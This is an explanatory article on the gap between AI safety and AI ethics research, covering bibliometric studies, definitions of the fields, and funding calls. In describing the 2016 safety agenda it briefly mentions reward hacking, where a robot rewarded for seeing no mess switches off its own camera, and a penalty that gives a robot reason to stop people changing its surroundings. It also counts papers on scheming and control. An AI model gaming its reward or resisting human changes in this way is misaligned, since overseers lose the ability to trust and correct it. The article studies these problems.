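# Why few researchers combine technical AI safety with AI fairness and ethics

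## The two fields and what it means to work in both

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety and AI ethics are research fields concerned with harm from AI. AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from failing, serving malicious users or escaping human control, and often focus on severe or catastrophic harm. AI ethics researchers study the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems and the effects of these systems on society. Both fields have taken their present shape since the mid-2010s, and both include many computer scientists. Few people do substantial work in both, and researchers disagree about why.

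### What researchers in each field ask

Nobody in either field wants an unsafe or unfair system. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the fields by what researchers look for when they judge a design. AI safety researchers ask whether a system allows for everything people might want, given that its designers cannot list those wants in advance. Researchers in fair machine learning, the technical core of AI ethics, ask whether they can turn a choice about who gets what into a computation with clear consequences.

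*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) contrasts how the two fields explain failures. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to the institutions and long-standing inequalities around the system. This difference leads to lasting confusion over "alignment", which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values intended for it. Safety researchers see the difficulty as getting the system to pursue the goal at all, while ethics researchers are concerned with whose goal it was.

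*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an example that shows how safety researchers reason. It describes an office-cleaning robot to illustrate "accidents", the paper's term for unintended harm from poorly designed systems. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective doesn't mention vases, and no designer can list every fragile thing beforehand. An obvious repair is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state, $s_i$, and its starting state, $s_0$. But this penalty also gives the robot a reason to stop anybody else from changing the room. A better version compares the present state with how the room would have turned out under a passive policy, $\pi_{null}$, in which the robot stood still. This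 fails when stopping is itself dangerous, as when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. The penalty also depends on how distance is measured, since a spinning fan can register as constant change or none at all.

Studies in AI ethics start from a system already in use more often than technical safety research does. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) traces the field to such studies, including Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which found that commercial software classified gender more accurately for some groups of people than for others. Silva also discusses a health-care algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients. Researchers call this approach sociotechnical because it considers a system together with the people, organisations and institutions around it.

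### Where the fields came from

AI safety has its roots in philosophical writing about existential risk, the danger that some event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing on AI as an existential risk by 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could lead to anything from wonderful to catastrophic outcomes, so alignment work has to come before the machine is built. Yudkowsky argues that any such machine built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction.

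The 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, who then worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, had a different tone. They listed five problems ready for experiment:

- avoiding negative side effects, such as the broken vase;
- avoiding reward hacking, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own camera;
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people cannot check every decision;
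- safe exploration, so that a robot trying out mopping strategies never puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning sound behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

Roytburg and Miller treat this agenda as the philosophers' worries in operational form. But Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to needless speculation, listed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under "Futurist Community", and relied on existing machine-learning research. The agenda seems to come from both the philosophers' worries and machine-learning research, so a person can do technical safety work without holding any view about extinction.

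On the ethics side, Dean and colleagues trace awareness of bias in data-driven systems to data-mining researchers in roughly the mid-2000s. Interest grew after the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of racial inequality in software used in pretrial detention decisions, and after legal scholars argued that such systems could violate anti-discrimination law. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had been running for over four years when ACM FAccT (2018) announced a full conference, to be held on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. The programme included computer scientists, statisticians, social scientists and lawyers. The first contributed paper in the proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), was about discrimination in online advertising. The conference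 was called FAT* until 2020 and has been called FAccT since.

The other main ethics conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), had opened in New Orleans three weeks earlier. It began as a venue for both fields and became associated with ethics only later. Its founding call listed "value alignment" alongside data bias, regulation and lost jobs. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute among the sponsors, and AIES's *Panels* page describes the opening event as a public discussion of superhuman intelligence.

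### Where each field publishes

FAccT and AIES are still the two main venues for AI ethics, but *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety. The newest safety work often comes out as preprints and blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to search the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to assemble a collection of it. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) now holds an annual conference. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) notes that this conference draws a substantial technical safety community, unlike FAccT and AIES.

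Most peer-reviewed safety papers appear at the big general conferences. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing and three on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 97.1% appeared at the general conferences and 63 at the ethics ones. But 65.8% of the 4,226 ethics papers also appeared at the general conferences. The two fields publish at the same conferences more than their reputation suggests, so a paper's venue is a poor guide to its field.

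For these figures, the model read only titles and abstracts and had to give each paper a single main class, so a paper that belonged equally to both fields was counted in only one. The figures also leave out work that never reached a conference, and this omission probably matters more for safety than for ethics.

### What counts as AI safety

Researchers dispute whether a biased AI system is also an unsafe one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, hold that it is. Under their Safety Conception, a project is AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. They expect that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but they find narrower conceptions in practice. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, it is a branch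 of safety engineering and uses that discipline's methods for identifying hazards and estimating risks.

They object that each narrower definition of safety excludes work that everyone recognises as safety research. A definition that required engineering would exclude Bostrom's arguments, which involve none. One that required a link to catastrophe would exclude much technical work, because most of it consists of experiments on present-day models and has no special tie to disaster. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of its training text.

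Silva's counts support them on the catastrophe test. Interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. A total of 28 papers cover control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, though more of that work may be in preprints.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument is weaker. They compare imagined research communities, and they define the one built on the Safety Conception as ranking projects by how much harm each is expected to prevent, so it naturally prevents the most. Real researchers would still have to weigh a small chance of enormous harm against the near-certainty of a lesser one, even if they shared conferences and company teams, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. On whether catastrophic risk would lose out, they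 reply that it would get the priority it merits, and they suspect that it would not outrank other work.

The broad definition also doesn't cover all of AI ethics, as they acknowledge. Questions about legitimate power, or about justice for people a system has already harmed, are not mainly about reducing harm.

The line between the two fields has also moved over time. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues set fairness aside as a related problem, together with privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy, though they thought "fruitful intersection" with their own topics was likely. Silva's definition of safety, modelled on the usage of leading AI developers, now includes misuse and the interpretation of models, which cover much of what the 2016 list called abuse and transparency. Fairness and privacy stayed on the ethics side. Yet Amodei and colleagues also proposed an experiment to build a speech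 recogniser whose stated confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech, and it is hard to say why that should count as a study of distributional shift and not of discrimination. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that people also treat "alignment" inconsistently, sometimes as a third camp and sometimes as part of either field.

The number of people who work in both fields depends on how the fields are defined. Under the Safety Conception, almost everyone who studies bias is already a safety researcher, so the shortage disappears by definition, even though bias researchers and other safety researchers may still never read each other's work. Under the Catastrophic Conception, very few technical researchers would count as safety researchers at all. The definitions at the start fall between these two. They count research on interpretability and misuse as safety even if it doesn't address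 extinction, and they place fairness under AI ethics.

### Three tests of being hybrid

"Working in both" can mean at least three things, each with its own test. A researcher passes the person test, and is a hybrid researcher, if they have published substantial technical work in AI safety and substantial work in AI fairness and ethics. A paper passes the paper test if it uses the methods of both fields within one framework. It passes the result test if one of its results answers a question that people in both fields ask, whatever methods produced the answer. A paper that passes the paper test or the result test is hybrid work, whoever wrote it.

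The paper test is somewhat informative because the two fields usually use different methods. In Silva's data, 37.6% of safety papers analyse a model's internals, compared with 2.2% of ethics papers, while 10.5% of ethics papers include studies of people, compared with 1.1% of safety papers. The methods still overlap, since 68.5% of ethics papers also use automated metrics.

Ana, an invented researcher, has published two papers at a machine-learning conference on the internal features that make a language model refuse dangerous requests, and two at FAccT based on interviews with tenants whom screening software had rejected. She passes the person test. But her papers fail the other tests, because no single paper of hers combines the interviews with the model analysis, and none of her findings in one field answers a question in the other. Ben, also invented, has spent his career auditing hiring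 software. He and a safety engineer wrote one paper together, for which they traced how a hiring model represents gender internally and then interviewed applicants the model had rejected. That paper passes the paper test, but neither of them passes the person test, because all of Ben's other work is in ethics and all of the engineer's is in safety.

Published papers can pass the result test with the methods of one field. Silva lists several that found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These findings bear on whether a safeguard works, which is a safety question, and on whom it fails, which is an ethics question, although the researchers published them as ethics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) starts from safety. It matches each of three problems from the 2016 agenda to a real-world case and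 examines what existing safety frameworks overlook.

Published measures do not always distinguish between the tests. Roytburg and Miller score each paper by the share of its matched keywords that belong to safety rather than ethics, and label anything between the extremes "mixed". They then pool each author's papers and score the author in the same way. Ana would be a mixed author with no mixed paper. Someone who had written only papers like Ben's joint one would also be a mixed author, without a separate body of work in either field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to the paper test by rating integration from 1 to 4, with 4 for papers that build a joint framing, method or proposal to serve both fields. But agreement on these scores began at a kappa of 0.38 (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect) and reached 0.62 only after they had read the classifying model's reasons and revised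 some of their own judgements.

### Five explanations

There are five competing explanations for the shortage of hybrid researchers. The funding explanation is that the two fields' funders want different things, and few of them pay for work that serves both. The careers and training explanation is that supervisors, hiring committees and employers reward depth in one field and give young researchers little reason to build a record in a second. The translation explanation is that it takes time and effort to learn another field's concepts, methods and standards of evidence, and to explain one's own work in those terms. The conflict explanation is that the two communities disagree about values and politics, sometimes publicly and bitterly, which discourages people from joining both. The last explanation is that specialisation is sensible because the problems differ enough that most researchers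 achieve more by staying with one set.

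## How rare hybrid researchers and papers are

All five explanations rest on the premise that hybrid researchers and papers are rare. In two large studies relevant to this premise, Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how far papers in each field engage with the other. Both studies found a wide gap between the fields, and at least part of it is real. But neither study counted hybrid researchers, and some of the headline claims in the co-authorship study don't match its tables.

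### Sorting papers and authors by keyword

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover AI, machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field, and found 11,831 papers that matched at least one. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't actually about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

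The keywords also decided the labels: papers and authors with keywords from only one list are "pure", and the rest are "mixed".

| Label | Papers | All authors | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 9,634 (46.5%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 3,792 (18.3%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| All labels | 6,442 | 20,690 | 4,564 |

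Surprisingly, the last column shows that most people who had published more than once were mixed authors. If every mixed author were a hybrid researcher, there would be no shortage to explain.

Authors counted as mixed almost certainly aren't all hybrid researchers. One keyword from the other field's list is enough to make an author mixed, however many papers they have written in their own field. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could appear in the abstract of any empirical paper, so a fairness researcher who mentions validation once is counted as mixed. On a set of 225 hand-labelled papers, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. A language model filtered out papers that belonged to neither field, but the remaining papers kept their keyword labels.

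Authors also become more likely to be mixed simply by publishing more. Among the 16,126 authors with a single paper, 9.1% are mixed, about the same share as for papers. If authors with exactly two papers had drawn both at random from the whole collection, the chance would be $0.446^2$ that both were pure safety and $0.459^2$ that both were pure ethics, so about 59% of these authors would be mixed. If instead nobody ever changed fields and the mixed papers were spread among authors at random, about 18% would be mixed. The real figure is 51%, though it includes people with many more than two papers. Some authors probably do cross between the fields, less often than they would by chance, but we can't tell from the keywords how many have done substantial work in both.

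### Homophily and null models in a network of ten authors

Roytburg and Miller give the most weight to homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. In a small invented network, authors A to E work in safety and authors F to J work in ethics. A link joins two people who have written a paper together.

- In safety, C has written with A, B, D and E, and A has written with B.
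- In ethics, H has written with F, G, I and J, and F has written with G.
- Across the fields, C has written with H, and E has written with J.

There are 12 links, and 10 of them join people in the same field, so homophily is 10/12, or 83.3%.

A null model can show whether 83.3% is higher than chance would give. One such model keeps all the links and assigns the five safety labels and five ethics labels at random. Whatever label an author gets, four of the other nine authors share it, so on average 44% of the links would join people with the same label. Of the 252 ways to assign the labels, only the real one and the one with the two fields swapped reach 83.3%. The probability of getting such high homophily by chance (the p-value) is therefore 2/252, or about 0.8%.

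A second kind, the degree-preserving null model, keeps each author's label and number of co-authors but changes who has written with whom. For example, replacing the links A–B and F–G with A–F and B–G lowers homophily to 8/12. After many such swaps, any pattern that remains must come from the number of co-authors each person has.

Null models can also help identify findings that only look interesting. In 24 of the 25 pairs with one safety author and one ethics author (96%), every shortest path between the two includes C or H; the exception is E and J, who have written together. But shortest paths also depend on C or H in 42 of all 45 pairs in the network, including pairs within a field. If the field labels were shuffled, C and H would therefore still account for 93% of cross-field pairs on average. C and H connect the network as a whole, and the boundary between the fields has very little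 to do with their role.

### What the 83.1% covers

Roytburg and Miller limited the real network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, about 22% of the total. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. They ran two null models 1,000 times each, and the observed values were well above chance in both (p < 0.01). They conclude that more than four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively in one field.

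It isn't clear where the mixed authors went. They make up half the network, and a link between a mixed author and a safety author should lower homophily. But the three figures fit together exactly if there are no such links. Let $S$ be the number of links within safety, $E$ the number within ethics and $C$ the number between safety and ethics. Then

$$\frac{S}{S+C} = 0.735, \qquad \frac{E}{E+C} = 0.682,$$

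which gives $S = 2.77C$ and $E = 2.14C$. Overall homophily is then

$$\frac{S+E}{S+E+C} = \frac{4.92}{5.92} = 83.1\%.$$

The other homophily figures in the paper fit the same formula, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The calculation either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain which. If it excluded them, the 83.1% describes the 2,236 pure authors and omits the half of the network in which any hybrid researchers would be. If it assigned each to one side, many of the people counted in the figure don't work exclusively in one field.

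Despite this problem, it is still true that researchers in both fields mostly write with others in their own field. Of all links, 83.1% join people in the same group, far above the 51% or so expected for two groups of roughly this size if the labels made no difference.

A second network, which linked papers that shared authors, had lower homophily, at 71.2% overall and 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the links from safety papers lead outside safety. Prolific authors have an outsized effect on these figures, since an author with 20 papers creates 190 links and an author with two creates one. Roytburg and Miller take the lower homophily as a sign that a small number of "bridge" authors connect the two literatures. That seems right, although we don't know how many of those authors the keywords mislabelled.

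They also measured how easily authors can reach each other through chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random (p < 0.001). This shortfall does not by itself show an obstacle between the fields, because pairs within ethics are connected slightly less often (15.0%), although pairs within safety are connected more often (23.6%). By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average within-field pair is one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

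The 21.5% benchmark may also be too high. Shuffling labels doesn't change any links, so the benchmark should be close to the rate for any two authors in the network, including mixed authors. Mixed authors tend to have more papers than pure ones, and so more co-authors. Some of the shortfall probably arises because pure authors in each field have published less.

### Whether a few people hold the fields together

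In Roytburg and Miller's ranking of authors, the top 5%, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the top 1% lie on 58.0%. In their abstract, they mistakenly attribute this result to papers, writing that "just 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85%" of the connections between the fields. The final version, which IASEAI published in its conference proceedings in July 2026, has the same mistake and the same figures.

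C and H illustrate the larger problem. With shuffled labels, the top 5% of authors still lie on 86.4% of the paths. The real figure is 1.7 points higher, which is statistically significant (p < 0.05) but too small a difference to support much of a claim about the two fields. For the top 1%, the real figure is 58.0%, compared with 52.9% with shuffled labels. The degree-preserving null, which keeps each author's number of co-authors, gives lower figures of 77.0% for the top 5% and 38.3% for the top 1%. The real network therefore depends on its best-connected people more than would be expected from their numbers of co-authors alone, but it seems to depend on them nearly as much for contact within each field as for contact between the two.

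They then removed the best-connected authors in batches and reported a drop that "far outpaces the decay in our null models". Their table gives these shares of safety–ethics paths running through the top 5% of authors:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Degree-preserving null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
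| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The degree-preserving null model declines much faster than the real network, and the shuffled version declines at about the same rate. Roytburg and Miller also point out that the paths through the top 1% vanish once 100 authors are removed. The same happens in both null models, probably because the top 1% is only about 46 people, all of whom have been removed by then.

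This measure can't establish fragility, because a falling share could mean either that contact between the fields has collapsed or that it now happens through other people. A count of the safety–ethics pairs that could still reach each other after each removal would be more useful. The homophily figures are better evidence. Homophily rises from 83.1% to 90.7% without the 400 best-connected authors, so these authors do collaborate across the fields more than the rest.

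Collaboration within AI safety also depends on a few people. In *What holds AI safety together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, social science doctoral students mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and over 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. The students ranked authors by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Fewer than 10% of authors had several affiliations across the papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career rather than from graduate school to a first job in industry.

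Part of this result comes from how the students measured it. An author with a single paper always has a betweenness of zero, because all of their co-authors have also written with each other. Such an author also has fewer chances to appear with two affiliations. So people who publish repeatedly will tend to have several affiliations and a central position, whether or not moving between employers made them central.

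The students chose the papers by hand, beginning with landmark papers, following researchers' work online and checking the result against four reading lists. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together* thought 200 papers were too few and estimated that adding papers from fellowship programmes and similar organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students agreed they should compare their results with a larger, less selective set. They also accepted that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation, which would make universities look more central than they are.

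The students sorted people by sector, so their study can't be used to count hybrid researchers. They report an assortativity of 0.087 for the network of institutions, on a scale where 0 means that groups mix as they would by chance and 1 means that they never mix. Roytburg and Miller's homophily figures convert to about 0.66 on the same scale. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because the first network links institutions and the second links authors. Still, the boundary between universities and companies within safety seems much easier to cross than the boundary between safety and ethics.

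### Counting papers that engage with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh judged each paper by its contents instead of using keyword labels. They used 3,555 papers: 1,775 from FAccT and AIES, covering every year since 2018, and the 1,780 in the safety collection they had assembled. They gave each paper's title, abstract and, where available, full text to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and asked it for two scores from 1 to 4.

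One was the integration score. The other was for engagement, meaning how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper that never addresses the other field scores 1. One that cites it in passing scores 2, and one that makes its positions a major thread scores 3. A score of 4 means that the other field's positions, or the relationship between the two, are the paper's central topic. They counted 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes of engagement. Leaving out 19 papers for which they had no full text, the counts were:

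| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers and critical bridging for about 1.7%. Of the 59 bridging papers, 38 came from the safety collection and 21 from the ethics collection. Most papers never refer to the other field (60% of those in safety and 75% of those in ethics).

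The scores behind the 95.4% show only that engagement is absent, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. Somebody tracing the circuits inside a language model may have no reason to discuss fairness, and most papers in any specialised field ignore neighbouring fields. Without scores for another pair of related fields, we can't tell whether 95.4% is unusual. The safety collection is also broad enough to include *Consistency Models*, which presents a method for generating images, and every paper of this sort adds to the disengaged total.

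The figure for critical bridging, on the other hand, is probably too low as a count of hybrid work. Under the model's instructions, using the other field's concepts or methods doesn't count as engagement. A safety paper that also covers fairness gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses AI ethics as a field. A paper that combines a fairness metric with a robustness technique doesn't count as integrated unless it treats each as a concern of its own field and connects them. Ben's invented paper on a hiring model, which passes the paper test, could easily be classed as disengaged.

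The choice of papers biases the result in the same direction. The ethics half of the sample comes only from FAccT and AIES, but Silva found about two-thirds of ethics papers at general conferences, where technical fairness research is likely to appear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work framed as "sociotechnical AI safety" because it is unclear how this differs from ordinary safety research, though they call it a natural candidate for bridging the two fields.

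To check the model's scoring, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 randomly chosen disengaged ones. For engagement, agreement (kappa) was 0.48 at first and 0.68 after the researchers had revised their scores in response to the model's reasons. Agreement on integration was somewhat lower at both stages. The earlier figures are the better guide to reliability, because the revised scores were no longer independent of the model.

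This check was much better at catching papers wrongly counted as bridging than at finding bridging papers the model had missed, because it covered every paper first placed in a rare mode but only about 3% of the disengaged ones. If 2% of the disengaged papers were actually critical bridging, those roughly 67 papers would more than double the total. A random sample of 100 disengaged papers would include only about two of them.

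Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers from the two collections have become more similar in wording over time, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. They suggest that the fields may be converging, but warn that the cause may instead be AI writing tools making all scientific prose more alike.

### The count under each test

There is no count of the people who pass the person test. The closest figure is the 2,328 mixed authors, which is almost certainly a large overestimate for the conferences it covers and leaves out anyone whose safety work has appeared only in preprints or blog posts. The 59 bridging papers don't help much either, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted papers, not people, and philosophers with no technical safety research could have written many of them. Technical safety researchers may have written few of them, since none of the 59 addresses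 robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers.

Estimates of the share of papers that pass the paper test range from 1.7% to 9.5%, depending on what a paper must do to count. The higher figure includes every paper with keywords from both lists, many of which only mention the other field's vocabulary. The lower figure, 59 papers, also requires a paper to discuss the other field's positions, which the test doesn't ask for. Counting every paper with a high integration score, whatever its engagement, matches the test more closely. This adds the 72 papers in compartmentalised coexistence, for a total of 131, or 3.7%. Those 72 are an awkward addition because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe coexistence as lacking substantive integration, yet assign papers to it because their integration scores are high. The count would still miss papers like Ben's. A few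 per cent is therefore a reasonable guess, though the true share could be somewhat higher.

Nobody has tried to count papers that pass the result test. Someone would have to read the findings and judge whether they answer a question in both fields, which keywords and engagement scores can't show. For example, the papers on toxicity filters that fail speakers of African American English would pass, but a keyword search might class them as pure ethics, and an engagement score would class them as disengaged unless they discussed AI safety as a field. Citations might help, since a result that matters to both fields should attract readers from both. Roytburg and Miller decided against using citations because they consider them a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that their network can't detect ideas that pass between people who never write together. The result test might well find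 more hybrid work than the other two tests.

The most useful missing number is probably a simple count of people who have published, say, at least two technical safety papers and at least two on fairness or ethics, judged by what the papers are about. Both teams have released their data, so someone could make a first attempt without collecting new papers. The count would need to be compared with counts for other pairs of fields, such as safety and computer security, or fairness and privacy, because few researchers do substantial work in any two fields. We don't yet know whether safety and ethics share fewer people than other neighbouring fields do.

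## The explanation from funding: what funders ask for and pay for

Funders say what they will pay for in public calls for proposals, so we can check much of the funding explanation directly. Most calls neither ruled out hybrid work nor rewarded it. It is much harder to tell whether this keeps anyone from working in both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that separate funding sources could make it impractical to bring the two communities together, but they leave the question to sociologists and anthropologists.

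### Why separate funders might not pay for hybrid work

AI safety depends heavily on a few private donors. US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society. Many of these donors have close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI in roughly the two years from January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, though the article criticises the insularity of the field that this money helped to build.

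AI ethics seems to get more of its funding from general-purpose foundations and public research agencies. In October 2025, for example, ten US foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Much of that money may go to advocacy and the arts, so the total is a poor measure of how much is available for fairness research.

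Separate funders could shut out good hybrid work even if each of them acts sensibly. Suppose a safety funder and an ethics funder have £1 million each, enough to back one project. Each can fund a specialised project in its own field, which it values at 10, or the same hybrid project, which it values at 7. Both choose their specialised project, so the hybrid project gets nothing, although it is worth 14 to the two funders combined.

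More generally, let $s$ be the hybrid project's value to the safety funder, $e$ its value to the ethics funder, and $t$ the value each funder puts on its best specialised project. The hybrid project loses both competitions if

$$s < t \quad \text{and} \quad e < t,$$

but it is still worth more than either specialised project if $s + e > t$. With $t = 10$, a hybrid project that both funders value equally falls into this gap whenever that value is between 5 and 10.

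The funders could solve the problem by splitting the cost. Each would then pay £500,000 for something it values at 7, which is a better rate than 10 for £1 million. So having separate funders explains the problem only if it is also hard for them to find each other, agree on a project and share control of it. If the hybrid project did neither job well and was worth only 4 to each funder, they would be right to turn it down.

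Funders sometimes share costs. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for fairness research with Amazon and for safety research with Open Philanthropy, and the UK government's AI institute has assembled a coalition to pay for alignment research. In each case, the partners wanted the same kind of research. Sharing costs this way makes each field's own programmes bigger but does not make hybrid proposals more competitive.

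For this explanation to hold, researchers would also have to move to the topics that funders pay for, and some apparently do. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe write that academic language researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. Open Philanthropy wrote in its *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for technical safety research, that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and do influential work. Nobody in either case measured how many would have moved without the money, but it would be strange if large grants had no effect on what people study.

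### What six programmes asked for

Six programmes give a fair picture of what funders have offered. NSF ran two, Fairness in AI and *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy issued one call for technical research and another for governance research. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* summarises the governance call. The UK's AI Safety Institute offered grants for "systemic" safety, which means protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI in use. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) sets out the terms. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on alignment and on keeping AI under human control.

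| Programme | Date of call | Sum | Main stated criteria | Work across AI safety and AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI (NSF and Amazon) | 2021 | $7.6 million; $600,000 to $1 million each | Driven by fairness; new computer science; several disciplines where needed | Allowed; mixing disciplines rewarded |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures) | 2023 | $20 million over two years; up to $1.5 million each | A precise safety property and rigorous evidence for it | Allowed if it fits the safety criteria; not rewarded |
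| Systemic safety grants (UK) | 2024 | £4 million at first; up to £200,000 each | Innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable | Invited, but work on models themselves excluded |
| AI governance (Open Philanthropy) | 2024 | – | Theory of change, track record, judgement, risks, cost-effectiveness, scale | Allowed if it reduces catastrophic risk; not rewarded |
| Technical AI safety (Open Philanthropy) | 2025 | About $40 million; $50,000 to $5 million each | Fit with 21 research areas | Allowed; not prioritised |
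| Alignment Project (UK-led) | 2025 | Over £15 million at launch; £50,000 to £1 million each | Fit with priority areas; strength of the application | Mixing disciplines encouraged, for work on alignment and control |

No criterion in the table requires work across the two fields or gives a proposal extra marks for it. The UK's systemic grants come closest, but they also have the clearest exclusion.

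The two NSF programmes make the best comparison, because one agency ran both and they were of similar size. ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness* reports that the two partners would each contribute up to $10 million to the fairness programme over three years. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the safety programme, a quarter of the planned total, and NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards. Donors had little say over individual grants in either programme. Amazon couldn't observe the reviews of fairness proposals. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it, could observe the safety reviews, but NSF made the decisions. If private donors influenced this research, they did so mainly by helping to decide that there would be separate calls for fairness and safety.

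Applicants to NSF's Fairness in AI program had to show that fairness was driving the project. NSF required the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, so a sociologist without that expertise could join a team but not lead it. Reviewers also had to consider whether the proposal drew on several disciplines "as needed and appropriate", so proposals got some credit for including social scientists.

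In its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, NSF asked for work closer to engineering. Applicants had to state in plain language what it would mean for their system to be safe, list the conditions under which the guarantee would hold, and test it rigorously. The four extra review criteria covered the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers and proposals that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy.

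Yet the two calls overlapped on distributional shift, one of the central problems of technical safety. The contributions NSF wanted on fairness included algorithms that adjust when the data from different population groups differ between training and testing. In the safety call, it wanted systems that generalise safely to unfamiliar settings and don't report unjustified confidence there. Someone building the speech recogniser that the 2016 safety agenda proposed could have applied to either programme with much the same method. NSF also named criminal justice, where fairness researchers have worked for years, as a setting where safety mattered.

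So a technical researcher could have built a record in both fields with NSF money, one grant at a time. Neither set of reviewers would have given extra credit for that record, but they wouldn't have had to reject it either. Under NSF's general criteria, which applied to both calls, reviewers consider whether a project will advance knowledge "within its own field or across different fields", so hybrid work counts equally with specialised work.

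### One hybrid proposal under four calls

As a test, suppose Ben and his co-author, the safety engineer, had applied to four of the programmes for a grant for the project in his invented paper. The project combined tracing how a hiring model represents gender with interviews of rejected applicants.

Under Fairness in AI, they could have proposed the whole project. The engineer would have had to lead it, and they would have had to offer some new computer science and try it in a real system. The interviews would have counted in their favour if reviewers thought the project needed them.

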